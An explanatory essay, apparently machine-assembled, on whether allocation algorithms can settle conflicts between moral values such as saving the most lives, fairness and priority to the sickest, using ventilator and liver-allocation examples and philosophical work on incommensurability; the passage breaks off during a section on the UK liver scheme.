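# Value conflict in automated allocation: can an algorithm decide between competing moral claims?

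## Scarce goods, competing values and what an allocation algorithm does

Automated allocation uses computable rules to decide who receives a good when there is too little for everyone with a claim to it. Donated organs are the standard case, but ventilators in a pandemic and donated food raise the same problem. An allocation algorithm is a computable rule that ranks the claimants. It can be a points formula that a clerk could work out on paper, a statistical model fitted to patient records, or a language model. People disagree about whether priority should go to the sickest, the youngest, those who will benefit most, or those who have waited longest. A person or an algorithm has to decide how much weight each of these considerations gets.

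### The Seattle committee

Much of the modern debate goes back to Seattle in the early 1960s, before computers were involved. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, devised a tube that let doctors connect a patient to an artificial kidney repeatedly, so permanent kidney failure was no longer always fatal. The treatment centre that opened in January 1962 had three machines and room for about nine patients, according to Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought* (2010). The county medical society appointed seven unpaid, anonymous citizens to choose among the candidates doctors had found medically suitable.

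The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) described the committee's work in "They Decide Who Lives, Who Dies", an article for *LIFE* magazine. The doctors advised the committee to reject children and anyone over 45, but gave it no other guidelines. The members limited the field to residents of Washington State, reasoning that state taxes had paid for the research. They then listed the factors they would weigh for the remaining candidates: age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential. They did not specify how much weight each factor should carry.

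A meeting that Alexander pieced together from the members' memories shows the trouble. There were five candidates for two places. One member thought that a chemist and an accountant had the most to offer society because they were the best educated. In Sanford's telling, the banker replied that both men had provided for their families, so their deaths would burden society less. The surgeon took a businessman's church work as a sign of the strength that the treatment demanded, but the lawyer remarked that it would also help him endure a lingering death, so the same fact could count for or against a man. After an hour and a half, the committee chose the businessman, who had three children, and an aircraft worker with six.

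Alexander concluded dryly that a candidate would do well to father many children, throw away his money and fall ill when few others were dying of the same disease. In a 1967 law review article that Sanford quotes, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of judging people by a "middle-class suburban value system" that would have turned away a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau. They did not know which selection rule was best, but thought any of the alternatives they considered was better than ad hoc comparisons of social worth. Christopher Blagg, a former director of the centre, defended the committee in University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*, arguing that someone had to choose when there were so few machines and so little money. By his count, 20 of 80 medically suitable candidates were rejected between 1962 and 1967.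 Selection stopped in 1971, when there was enough money to treat everyone, and a year later Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance, to kidney failure. Funding cannot end the shortage of hearts and livers in the same way.

The critics complained that the committee had no fixed rule, so a candidate's fate depended on who else was on the list that week and who spoke up. They also complained that it looked at the wrong things. A points formula would have fixed the first problem but not necessarily the second, since a formula that gave five points for churchgoing would also have been consistent.

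### The principles on offer

*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) sorts the criteria usually proposed for allocation into eight principles under four headings.

Nobody can use half a ventilator, so treating people equally means giving them equal chances, by lottery or by queue. A lottery needs little information and is hard to corrupt, but it gives the same chance to someone who stands to gain 40 years of life and someone who stands to gain four months. A queue is less random than it looks, because in practice it favours people who are well informed, travel quickly and have no work shift or small child to keep them away.

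*Priority to the worst off* means treating the sickest first if "worst off" refers to how patients are now, or the youngest first if it refers to their whole lives, because the youngest have had the fewest years. Sickest-first can give an organ to a patient who will gain little from it while a healthier patient with a progressive disease declines. Strict youngest-first puts a two-month-old ahead of a 20-year-old, which most people find wrong.

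*Maximising benefit* can mean saving the most lives or the most years of life, and these aims can conflict. Saving one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years yields more life-years than saving three 70-year-olds who would each live another ten, but it saves two fewer lives.

Allocation by *social usefulness* can favour people for what they are expected to do, such as workers who make the vaccine, or for what they have already done, such as a patient who once donated a kidney. Most of the Seattle list belongs in this category.

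Persad and colleagues call a principle insufficient if it leaves out something that matters, and flawed if it includes something that does not. They reject first-come, first-served and sickest-first as flawed, and combine most of the other principles into a system that gives people between roughly 15 and 40 the best chance. Many people would classify the principles differently. *Pluralism and Allocation of Limited Resources* (Wilkinson, 2023) reviews surveys on the subject, including an American one in which respondents backed both treating the sickest first and saving the most lives. Persad and colleagues' remark that "there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation" still seems secure, because biology determines a patient's prognosis but not what a good prognosis entitles anyone to.

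### Three patients, one ventilator

Suppose that three patients need the only free ventilator, and that each will die without it. Bilal is an intensive-care nurse.

| Patient | Age | Chance of survival with the ventilator | Further years if the patient survives | Time left without it | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes | 70 | 80% | 12 | 12 hours | first |
| Bilal | 45 | 60% | 30 | 24 hours | third |
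| Chloe | 22 | 30% | 55 | 6 hours | second |

| Principle | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Most lives (highest chance of survival) | Agnes, Bilal, Chloe |
| Most life-years (chance × further years) | Bilal (18), Chloe (16.5), Agnes (9.6) |
| Youngest first | Chloe, Bilal, Agnes |
| Sickest first (least time left) | Chloe, Agnes, Bilal |
| Queue | Agnes, Chloe, Bilal |
| Social usefulness (the nurse, then by arrival) | Bilal, Agnes, Chloe |
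| Lottery | any order, with a one-in-three chance each of coming first |

Three people can be ranked in six different orders, and the six fixed rules produce all six, even though the medical facts are the same in every row. Changing those facts can change a ranking. If the doctors put Chloe's chance at 33 per cent instead of 30, for example, she would overtake Bilal on life-years. But better measurement would not make the six rules agree.

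Researchers also use cases of this kind. *Winning the Lottery* (2025) compares ventilator protocols on nine invented patients aged 27 to 92. In *Principles of justice in health care rationing* (2000), Cookson and Dolan applied rival principles to a case of four patients that members of the public had discussed in small groups. The public seemed to want a mixture of the principles of need, maximising and equality.

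A value conflict arises when serving one value means sacrificing another. Even a single decision-maker can face one, as when a doctor alone on a night shift has to choose between Agnes and Chloe and feels the pull of both claims. In a stakeholder disagreement, different people rank the same values differently. In a British survey that Wilkinson reports, most respondents gave the last ventilator to the younger of two otherwise similar patients, while about a fifth preferred to toss a coin when the patients were 15 years apart in age. A vote can end that kind of disagreement, but it can't resolve a conflict that one doctor faces alone.

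Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values which cannot all be reduced to one. A monist holds that there is a single basic value, such as well-being, so every apparent conflict is about how much of it each option yields. A relativist holds that a ranking is right only relative to some person's or society's outlook. Pluralism does not imply relativism. Wilkinson points out that a pluralist policy need not include every value that somebody professes, or give equal weight to those it includes. Whether values without a common measure can be ranked is a further question. Plural values do not always conflict. Giving vaccines to the oldest and frailest first protects the worst off and, on the models that Wilkinson cites, also yields the greatest amount of healthy life. With ventilators, the same two aims often require treating different patients.

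### Where the values enter

An allocation algorithm has four places where a value judgement can get in.

An algorithm's *objective* is the quantity it is built to maximise or minimise. During the coronavirus pandemic, French guidance for intensive care aimed first to minimise deaths and then to maximise years of life saved. Belgian guidance focused on medical urgency. For the three patients above, changing the objective from lives saved to life-years saved moves the ventilator from Agnes to Bilal.

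A *weight* is a number that fixes how much one consideration counts against another in a score. Suppose a hospital wants to respect both survival and youth. It gives each patient one point per percentage point of survival chance, plus *w* points for every year that the patient falls short of 80:

- Agnes: 80 + 10*w*
- Bilal: 60 + 35*w*
- Chloe: 30 + 58*w*

Agnes gets the ventilator if *w* is below 0.8, Bilal gets it if *w* is between 0.8 and about 1.3, and Chloe gets it if *w* is higher. Medical tests can't determine which value of *w* is correct.

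Real protocols contain such numbers. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* simulates several American protocols built on the SOFA score, a standard measure of how badly a patient's organs are failing. Maryland's protocol gives one to four points as organ failure worsens, adds three if another illness is likely to cause death within a year, and gives priority to patients with the lowest totals. Because someone chose to add three points, the full difference between the best and worst bands, a patient with mild organ failure and metastatic cancer ties with a patient whose organs are failing catastrophically but who has no other disease.

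A *constraint* excludes a claimant or a consideration regardless of score. Seattle's age limit and residence rule excluded claimants, as do the exclusion criteria applied first in New York's ventilator guidelines, which *Simulating crisis triage* (2026) turns into code. Some American guidelines excluded considerations by banning the use of age or disability.

Tie-breaking rules also involve value judgements. New York's guidelines use a lottery to choose among adults whom the clinical criteria cannot separate. They reject first-come, first-served because it penalises poorer people, as *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* explains. Wide scoring bands produce many ties and so leave many decisions to the lottery. Wilkinson recommends treating patients with slightly different prospects as equals for this reason, to give equality some weight.

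These choices change who gets treated. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (2020) applied two guidelines to the records of the same critically ill patients. One guideline put 4.3 per cent of admissions in the lowest priority group, and the other put 8.9 per cent there. The two groups contained mostly different patients.

### The Pareto frontier

Computers are good at clearing away options that are worse on every count. Take 100 patients, 50 ventilators and two goals: save as many lives as possible, and keep the chance of treatment as high as possible for whichever group of patients has the lowest. Four policies might perform as follows (the figures are invented):

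| Policy | Lives saved | Lowest group's chance of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Best survival chance first | 40 | 5% |
| Weighted lottery | 36 | 30% |
| Plain lottery | 30 | 50% |
| Queue | 29 | 20% |

The weighted lottery, which gives more tickets to patients with better survival odds, does better than the queue on both goals, so a hospital that cares about only these two goals has no reason to keep the queue. The other three policies form the Pareto frontier, which means that none of them can be improved on one goal without doing worse on the other. Moving from the plain lottery to the weighted one saves six more lives, but the lowest group loses 20 percentage points. The frontier shows the size of this trade-off but doesn't determine whether the hospital should accept it.

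Whether the queue is on the frontier also depends on which goals are included. Persad and colleagues mention that a queue lets doctors avoid taking a ventilator away from a patient who is already on it. If that counts as a third goal, the queue may return to the frontier.

### Formulas, regressions and machine learning

Many deployed allocation algorithms are fairly simple. *XGBoost Outperforms Traditional Transplant Regulatory Models Based on Regression* (2026) describes American transplantation as relying predominantly on regressions, which are equations fitted to past records to predict an outcome. The scores it lists include the one that has ranked liver patients by risk of death since 2002. Machine learning for kidney allocation remains limited to pilot programmes and research, according to the American Society of Nephrology's statement *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to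 Improve Kidney Care* (2025). The review *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* (2026) includes 17 articles that use machine learning to prioritise liver patients. Several report better predictions than the existing score, but the samples are often small. One has nine deaths among 193 candidates.

A neural network that forecasts deaths on the waiting list more accurately will carry out a sickest-first policy more accurately, but it doesn't settle whether the sickest should come first. That moral question is the same whether the algorithm is a points formula, a regression or a neural network.

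### Three senses of "adjudicate"

The question of whether an algorithm can decide between moral claims combines three separate tasks. *Applying* a ranking means following an order of values that is already settled. Once a hospital has fixed *w* at 1, for example, a spreadsheet can allocate the ventilator to Bilal, who scores 95 points to Agnes's 90 and Chloe's 88. *Setting* a ranking means choosing *w*. *Justifying* it means giving Agnes and Chloe, or their families, reason to accept the result. A system has machine authority if its own output settles which value prevails and no person or body has settled this beforehand.

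The Seattle committee set its ranking afresh for each list of candidates and applied it in the same conversation. It did little to justify the ranking to those it passed over. In a 1965 television documentary, a patient the committee had accepted could only guess why it had rejected others. The minister on the committee told Alexander that if he ever met a man he had voted against, he would face him and explain. Persad and colleagues go further, requiring that the public be able to understand, discuss and revise an allocation system. They add that a fair procedure does not guarantee a just result. A hospital could therefore choose its *w* openly, after hearing everyone, and still choose badly.

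## Can conflicting values be ranked at all?

If a hospital can choose its *w* badly, it seems it could also choose it well. That assumes there is a correct *w*, or at least a range of better ones, and philosophers disagree about this. They disagree about whether there is more than one basic value, and about whether anyone can rank options that serve different values.

### Loss after the right choice

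In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz trace the modern debate to "Two Concepts of Liberty", a 1958 lecture by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin suggested that different kinds of liberty may clash because they are absolute values with no common measure. Bernard Williams later pointed out that "no common measure" can mean several things. The mildest claim is that no single currency exists for comparing all values. A stronger claim is that some conflicts cannot be settled by appealing to an independent value, and a still stronger one is that some cannot be rationally settled by appealing to any value at all. The most extreme claim is that no value conflict has a rational solution. A transplant agency could accept the mildest claim and still have excellent reason to let one region fall slightly behind another if doing so saved 500 lives.

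One of the main arguments for pluralism appeals to regret. Williams and Michael Stocker argued that a person can choose rightly and still reasonably regret what they gave up. Someone who takes a £20 note instead of a £10 note does not regret losing the smaller one, because the larger note buys everything the smaller would have bought. Many moral choices are different. In *Moral craft*, Parker (2025) describes a religious woman, a composite drawn from his work with genetics professionals, who has given up her job to care for a child with a developmental disorder. She is pregnant again and learns that the second child would have the same disorder. She believes that termination is immoral, but after a long struggle she decides to have one because she could not properly support two children with the disorder. She thinks she chose rightly and still has regrets. On this argument, she would have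 nothing to regret if everything at stake had been an amount of a single value.

Monists can reply that a common measure exists even if people seldom notice it. Health, fairness and autonomy might all matter only because they contribute to happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* counts simplicity in monism's favour, since identifying the "super value" completes much of the hard work. It also warns that monism may be too simple to capture real moral life, while pluralists have to explain how their values relate to one another.

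Monists can also say that regret proves little. A doctor who cares only about years of life can give the ventilator to Bilal and still regret Agnes's death, because the years that Bilal gains are no use to her. A single value can produce this kind of regret when two people's interests conflict. This seems a good reply in allocation, where one person's gain is usually another's loss. It is less convincing for Parker's patient, who has broken one of her own deepest commitments to keep another. A monist could call her guilt a useful habit that has misfired, but that doesn't explain why the guilt seems appropriate. The argument from regret gives pluralism some support but doesn't prove it.

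### The small improvement test

Options can be ranked even when several values are at stake. James Griffin described a relation called trumping, in which any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. An agency that always saved the most lives, and considered regional fairness only to break ties, could rank every policy while recognising both values. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, stresses that incommensurability is a relation between options, not between the values behind them. For example, apples and oranges differ in kind, but a shopper can firmly prefer one mixed bag of fruit to another.

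A transplant system could share donated livers under one of two hypothetical policies. "Near" offers each liver to patients close to the donor hospital, so fewer organs deteriorate on the way. "Wide" offers each liver nationwide, which evens out access.

| Policy | Lives saved per year | Gap in the chance of a transplant between the best- and worst-served regions |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 900 | 30 percentage points |
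| Wide | 860 | 10 percentage points |

Suppose that an agency studies both policies for months and cannot say that either is better. They might be equally good. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a way to check in 1986, and Ruth Chang later named it the Small Improvement Argument. It runs as follows:

1. Neither Near nor Wide is better than the other.
2. Better cool boxes would let Near save 901 lives instead of 900, with the same regional gap. This version, "Near-plus", is better than Near.
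3. Near-plus is not better than Wide. One more life in 900 has not removed the agency's difficulty.
4. If Near and Wide were equally good, anything better than Near would also be better than Wide. Near-plus is better than Near but not better than Wide, so Near and Wide are not equally good.

Neither Near nor Wide is better than the other, and they are not equal, so they are incommensurable. One extra life would decide between two equal policies, such as two that differed only in the colour of their cool boxes, but it would not decide between Near and Wide. A big enough improvement could still settle that choice. For example, few people would hesitate to choose Near if it saved 1,500 lives.

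The argument depends mostly on its third step, which rests on a judgement that some people won't share. Anyone who thinks the 901st life makes Near-plus better than Wide can reject the conclusion.

### Incomparable, on a par, or just unclear

Raz's example was a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal job would not settle the matter. He concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks this goes too far. She argues that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that their work is too different for them to be exactly equal, but that it still makes sense to compare them. She calls the relation between them parity and counts it as a fourth alongside better, worse and equal.

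Chang argues for parity in small steps. Applied here, the argument starts with a version of Near that saves only 300 lives, with the same 30-point gap. Wide is plainly better than this version, so the two policies are comparable. The number of lives Near saves then rises one at a time. Chang holds that such a small change, in only one respect, can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, the policies are still comparable when Near reaches 900, and since neither is better and they are not equal, they must be on a par. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lists several critics of this argument. An obvious worry is that the argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does.

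Other philosophers deny that incommensurable options exist. Some say that the agency is just ignorant, and that one policy is better or the two are exactly equal, even if nobody can find out which. Wang answers with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. The student would have been torn even if he had known exactly what would follow from each choice. Defenders of the ignorance view can reply that he lacked knowledge about value, which no forecast could supply. This reply is hard to refute, but it assumes a truth that nobody knows how to discover.

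John Broome and others think that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. A man's hair may be thin enough that he is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting the hairs won't settle it. Similarly, they think it is indeterminate, rather than false, that Near is better than Wide. Broome also argued that this vagueness rules out incommensurability. His argument depends on a "collapsing principle": roughly, if it is false that Wide is better than Near, but not false that Near is better than Wide, then Near is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* offers a formal model that allows both vagueness and incommensurability.

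### Why a score ranks every pair

A formula that gives each policy a single number cannot reproduce the agency's judgements. Suppose the formula subtracts *w* lives for every percentage point of regional gap:

score = lives saved − *w* × gap

Near then scores 900 − 30*w* and Wide scores 860 − 10*w*. Once someone fixes *w*, each policy's score is a single number, so any two policies are either ranked or tied. Decision theorists call this property completeness.

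Near wins if *w* is below 2, and Wide wins if it is above 2. At exactly 2 both score 840, but this tie does not represent incommensurability, because Near-plus scores 841 and beats Wide. No value of *w* fits both the agency's first judgement and its third. Adding more goals or replacing the sum with a neural network makes no difference as long as each option still gets a single number.

A Pareto frontier needs no weights, and both policies are on it, since Near saves more lives and Wide has the smaller gap. But three agencies with quite different views would draw the same frontier:

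- One sets *w* at 1 and prefers Near, by 870 to 850.
- Another sets *w* at 2 and considers the policies equal.
- A third considers them incommensurable.

The small improvement test doesn't help here either, because it gives the same result whichever agency uses it. Adding Near-plus removes Near from the frontier and leaves Near-plus and Wide on it.

As a real example of this kind of analysis, Wang cites Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who used American transplant records to simulate hundreds of versions of seven schemes for distributing livers. They measured deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how the transplants were spread across levels of illness. The resulting frontiers showed which versions were worse on every measure, and the researchers left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers had made that hard choice, software could rank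 the candidates for every liver without another one arising.

### Wang's two problems

Wang draws two conclusions about AI agents, by which he means systems that choose actions to pursue objectives. The *Identification Problem* is that agents designed as optimisers cannot recognise incommensurable options, whether they maximise a score or compute a Pareto frontier. The *Resolution Problem* is that even an agent that recognised a hard choice could not resolve it as a person can.

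He expects the Identification Problem to cause trouble in three ways. Ethics experts might agree that no exact weighting of efficiency against fairness is correct, but a designer who has to enter exact weights can't encode that agreement. People may also distrust a decision-maker that never finds a choice hard, as they would distrust a student in Sartre's position who chose without anguish. Finally, records of past choices can mislead a system that learns from them. The record of someone choosing Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday looks the same whether they preferred Lisbon, picked at random between incommensurable options, or came to prefer it by thinking it over. A survey that makes people choose between two patients could also record a preference that nobody had.

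Chang has argued that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a human. Wang disagrees that this should be a general rule. People have long relied on ordinary computer programs that can't identify hard choices, and a self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to its driver would be dangerous. Wang's objection is weaker for liver allocation policy, which an agency can debate for months, than for a ventilator that a patient needs tonight.

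Wang's suggested remedy draws on work by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person to a jury whose members each hold a permissible ranking. He imagines an agent with several scoring models that use slightly different weights. If every model ranks the same option highest, the agent prefers that option. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models' rankings differ, the agent treats the choice as hard. Wang presents this ensemble as a concept and does not test it.

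### A system that reports "unranked"

For a points formula, the idea takes very little engineering. Suppose the agency considers any *w* from 1 to 3 admissible. The difference between two policies' scores changes in a straight line as *w* changes, so the software only has to check the two ends of the range:

| *w* | Near | Near-plus | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 | 871 | 850 |
| 3 | 810 | 811 | 830 |

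Near-plus beats Near at both ends of the range, so the system ranks it higher. Wide loses to both at one end and beats both at the other, so the system reports those pairs as "unranked". This matches all the agency's judgements, including the one that no single weight could reproduce. Near would have to save more than 20 extra lives to beat Wide across the whole range.

A partial ranking can still be useful. Take the earlier ventilator formula, which added *w* points for each year that a patient fell short of 80, and let *w* run from 0.5 to 1:

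| *w* | Agnes | Bilal | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 | 77.5 | 59 |
| 1 | 90 | 95 | 88 |

Chloe ranks below Agnes and Bilal at every admissible weight, but Agnes and Bilal are unranked relative to each other. The system therefore narrows the three candidates to two but does not determine which of them should live.

The Identification Problem is therefore a limit of particular designs, and a spreadsheet can avoid it. But the spreadsheet's result does not show that Near and Wide are incommensurable, because it depends on someone's decision to allow weights from 1 to 3. Setting that range is a value judgement, just as setting a single weight is. If the agency had stopped at 1.9, Near would have won at every weight and there would have been no hard choice.

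The word "unranked" is also ambiguous. The agency might have chosen its range because no weight within it is uniquely correct, because its members disagreed about the weight, or because it believes one weight is correct but does not know which. The software would produce the same output in each case, but the sensible response would differ. More research might help the agency find a correct weight, and a vote might end a disagreement, but neither would show that one of two incommensurable policies had been better all along. The people who set the range therefore need to record which of these reasons it reflects.

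Repeated choices create another problem. An agency that feels free to pick either of two unranked policies could replace Near-plus with Wide one year and Wide with Near the next. Each switch looks acceptable, but the agency ends up with Near, which saves one fewer life than Near-plus, and gains nothing in return. To avoid this, the system has to keep track of earlier choices.

### After "unranked"

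Donated livers must be allocated before philosophers agree on whether conflicting values can be ranked. Wang lists three ways for an agent to proceed once it has identified a hard choice: pass it to a person, pick at random, or resolve it. By resolving, he means forming a preference where the agent had none, through deliberation and without learning new facts. People do this by rethinking what they care about. If Sartre's student had decided to fight, he would have made himself into a somewhat different person.

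Wang says that no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives in a comparable way. Some systems adjust their own reward models, but only within procedures that people designed for their own purposes. He treats this as a fact about current technology and doesn't claim to prove it. He is also unsure whether anyone should build an agent that could do more, since its goals might drift from ours and become harder to interpret, and some trade-offs may be for humans to make. An agent that resolved the conflict between Near and Wide by changing its own objectives in this way would have machine authority, but one that drew lots on the agency's instructions would not.

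Language models complicate the argument because they readily generate explanations of why a choice is hard. Wang grants this, but he thinks that a language model only imitates a decision-maker by predicting text, without weighing objectives of its own. He also rejects measuring how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers, because a 50–50 split could mean that the options are incommensurable, that they are equal, or that the model is uncertain. Training on human labels could work in principle, he says, but few respondents can reliably distinguish "incommensurable" from "equal" or "not sure", and a panel of experts able to do so would not represent the public.

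Whether a model is really deciding or only playing a part matters less in a hospital than in a philosophy seminar, because if doctors act on its ranking, the patient at the bottom goes without either way. A researcher could run the small improvement test on a model by asking it to compare Near with Wide, and then Near-plus with Wide. Wang would object that behaviour alone can't reveal incommensurability. That may be so, but an outsider has to rely on much the same evidence to learn what committee members think.

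### If no weighting is correct

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues from Berlin's pluralism that there are no correct weights to find, so more study would not bring the agency closer to a true *w*. On this view, a Pareto frontier only postpones the problem, because the system must eventually select one policy, whether by a hidden weighting, an arbitrary tie-break, or asking a person every time. A higher-level rule for settling conflicts would be another value judgement, open to the same dispute. Surveys can't supply the answer either, because what people prefer does not establish what they ought to prefer.

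The obvious reply is that somebody has to choose anyway. An agency that refuses to set *w* and keeps Near is acting as if *w* were no higher than 2. Savulescu (2025) uses the example of speed limits, which trade safety against time, pleasure and freedom, in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*. More than one of the limits that countries set may be reasonable, but 100 kilometres an hour past school crossings in a crowded city centre is wrong. In the same way, there may be no correct *w* between 1 and 3, but a *w* of 50 would sacrifice up to 50 lives to narrow the regional gap by one point. Parker similarly argues that people can give reasons for a decision without appealing to one master value.

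So even if Spizzirri is right that no weight is uniquely correct, some weights can still be indefensible. Spizzirri's main warning is also broader than allocation formulas, since it is against permanently fixing values in increasingly autonomous systems. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, and a liver formula that a committee regularly reviews seems to fit that description.

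In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) proposes giving a machine much more of the weighing. Yaacov argues that earlier systems with several ethical theories collapse into monism because they select one theory for each decision. The proposed system would generate arguments from many moral perspectives, reject any that fell below a moral threshold, and weigh the rest in context. It is a conceptual design, and its builders would still have to decide where to set the threshold and which examples the system should learn its weights from.

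### A parliament of moral views

A moral parliament gives each moral outlook a number of delegates and then applies a fixed rule to their scores or votes. Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues built software that does this for health budgets, described in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*. Participants describe their general outlook by weighting six dimensions, such as present versus future people, or saving lives versus improving them. Experts estimate how each project's benefits divide along the same dimensions.

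On the tool's timing dimension, for example, the Rule of Rescue outlook gives present people a weight of 1 and future people 0. Antiviral drugs, whose benefits all fall in the present, score 1, while vaccine research, with a tenth of its benefits in the present, scores 0.1. The Social Engineer outlook gives present people a weight of 0.25 and future people 1, so the drugs score 0.25 and the research scores 0.925.

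Clatterbuck and colleagues tried the tool on three problems, with six hypothetical participants of different outlooks. In one, a local government had to divide a coronavirus grant among air filters in schools, enforcement of mask rules, antivirals, vaccine research and vaccination outreach. With equal representation, the result depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Borda count (points for each place in a ranking) | Vaccination outreach wins |
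| Approval voting | Money goes only to outreach and vaccine research |
| Bargaining, with a sixth of the budget each | Money goes to several projects, but none to mask enforcement |
| Highest total score | Everything goes to vaccine research |
| Best result for the least satisfied outlook | A very even split |
| Favourite of the largest delegation | No result, because all delegations are the same size |

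In a problem about maternal health, the voting methods chose either emergency obstetric units or a campaign against child marriage. In a third problem, about global health charities, malaria treatment for adults narrowly beat malaria prevention for young children, partly because the inputs included some benefit to autonomy for adult treatment and none for child prevention. Different estimates of that benefit could have changed the winner.

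The liver policies show on a small scale how the method can decide the outcome. Add a compromise policy, "Middle", and let ten delegates score the three policies from 0 to 10 (again with invented figures):

| Outlook | Delegates | Near | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives | 4 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Equal regions | 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Sickest first | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| *Total, counting every delegate* | 10 | 46 | 58 | 73 |
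| *Lowest score from any outlook* | | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Near is the largest delegation's favourite, Wide has the highest total score, and Middle's lowest score from any outlook is higher than the lowest score of either other policy. Any of the three can therefore win with the same delegates and the same scores, depending on how the winner is chosen.

Adding the scores also requires 10 points to mean the same thing in every outlook. Suppose the "most lives" delegates insist that three times as much is at stake for them, and their scores triple. Near then wins with 126 points, against 114 for Middle and 105 for Wide. The agency therefore has to decide how much a point under one moral theory is worth under another, which amounts to setting the weights it could not agree on. Voting by rank avoids this decision but ignores how strongly anyone feels, and Kenneth Arrow proved that no ranking rule can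 satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

Clatterbuck and colleagues call the process simulated deliberation, but it is closer to preference aggregation, since the modelled participants never exchange reasons or change their minds. The researchers admit that the current version may not represent absolute prohibitions properly, because it adds all considerations together. They also suggest asking participants which method they find fairest. That would help, but someone would still have to decide who sits in the parliament, how many delegates each outlook gets, and what to do if the participants disagree about the method.

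### Savulescu's collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu's approach uses moral theories and public opinion to correct each other. It builds on John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares general principles with intuitions about particular cases and revises one or the other until they fit. Savulescu's collective version uses the public's intuitions, gathered through interviews, citizens' juries, surveys or large online experiments.

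Savulescu illustrates the method with a rescue at sea. A coastguard can reach one sailor to the north or five to the south before a storm drowns whoever is left. The philosopher John Taurek argued for tossing a coin, to give all six an equal chance. In one survey by Savulescu and colleagues, only 2 of 109 people chose the coin, and the rest saved the five. Utilitarians would also save the five. So would contractualists who ask what each sailor would choose without knowing which boat he was in, since going south would give him a five-in-six chance of living. Savulescu takes this agreement between two theories and public opinion as strong support for saving the greatest number.

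The agreement between the two theories is weaker evidence than it looks, because in this case they make nearly the same argument. A self-interested sailor with an equal chance of being anyone will choose the policy that saves the most people, which is also what the utilitarian recommends. Savulescu himself says that a fuller exercise would include more theories.

He and Dominic Wilkinson turned the principle into a decision algorithm for allocating ventilators. The first step, which is mandatory, is to assess how much a ventilator would improve each patient's chance of survival and how long the patient would need it. Length of use matters because a ventilator can serve three times as many people if each needs it for two weeks instead of six.

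This step favours Agnes if all three of the earlier patients would need the ventilator for the same length of time. If Agnes needed it for three weeks and Bilal for two, Bilal would rank above her, because over six weeks one ventilator could treat two patients like Agnes and save 1.6 of them on average, or three like Bilal and save 1.8.

The later steps are optional and depend on which other values a society accepts. If there are still too few ventilators, egalitarians might hold a lottery, while utilitarians would consider the length and quality of the lives saved. Other versions could consider age, responsibility or past injustice. Savulescu suggests using collective reflective equilibrium to choose among these steps for a particular population. He argues that writing the steps out as a decision tree lets anyone who objects to a value or its position see where it enters and propose a change.

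Savulescu and his colleagues surveyed the public extensively, but he says that they did not try to bring the results into line with moral theories, so the algorithm did not come from a completed equilibrium. They made the first step mandatory because it reflected the strongest relevant preference in a worldwide survey about driverless cars, and because they judged it the least controversial.

The philosopher John Harris objects to using such surveys at all. He called the driverless-car study "useless" and thought it outrageous that mere preferences might decide who lives. Savulescu agrees that a preference needs a moral justification, but replies that philosophers have no agreed theory to use instead. Public opinion also varies. Many people would save the younger of two patients, but Savulescu notes that surveys in East Asian societies do not show this preference.

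Savulescu concedes that it is not yet clear how to decide whether a theory or an intuition should give way when they conflict. In one difficult case from his own surveys, respondents preferred to save people without disabilities over people with them, but he sees a strong argument for giving blind, deaf and paralysed patients equal consideration. Somebody has to decide whether that public preference is evidence about what is right or a prejudice to correct.

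## Livers in the United Kingdom: one objective for everyone

Since 20 March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme has ranked most adults on the United Kingdom's liver waiting list by a single number, the Transplant Benefit Score. The score is the time a patient can expect to live with the liver on offer, minus the time they can expect to live without a transplant. Both predictions cover only the next five years. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if the surgeons decline it, the offer goes to the patient with the next highest score.

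Nobody has to choose a *w* for this formula, but the subtraction implies one by giving a day of expected survival after the operation the same weight as a day of expected survival without it.

The list is long enough for the order to matter. It held 584 active adult patients at the end of March 2025, according to *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants*, a press release from NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service.

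### How benefit became the objective

Before 2018, a donated liver usually went to the transplant centre for the zone where the donor died, and the doctors there chose the patient, mainly by need. They could measure need with UKELD, a formula that uses a few blood tests to predict how soon a patient will die without a transplant.

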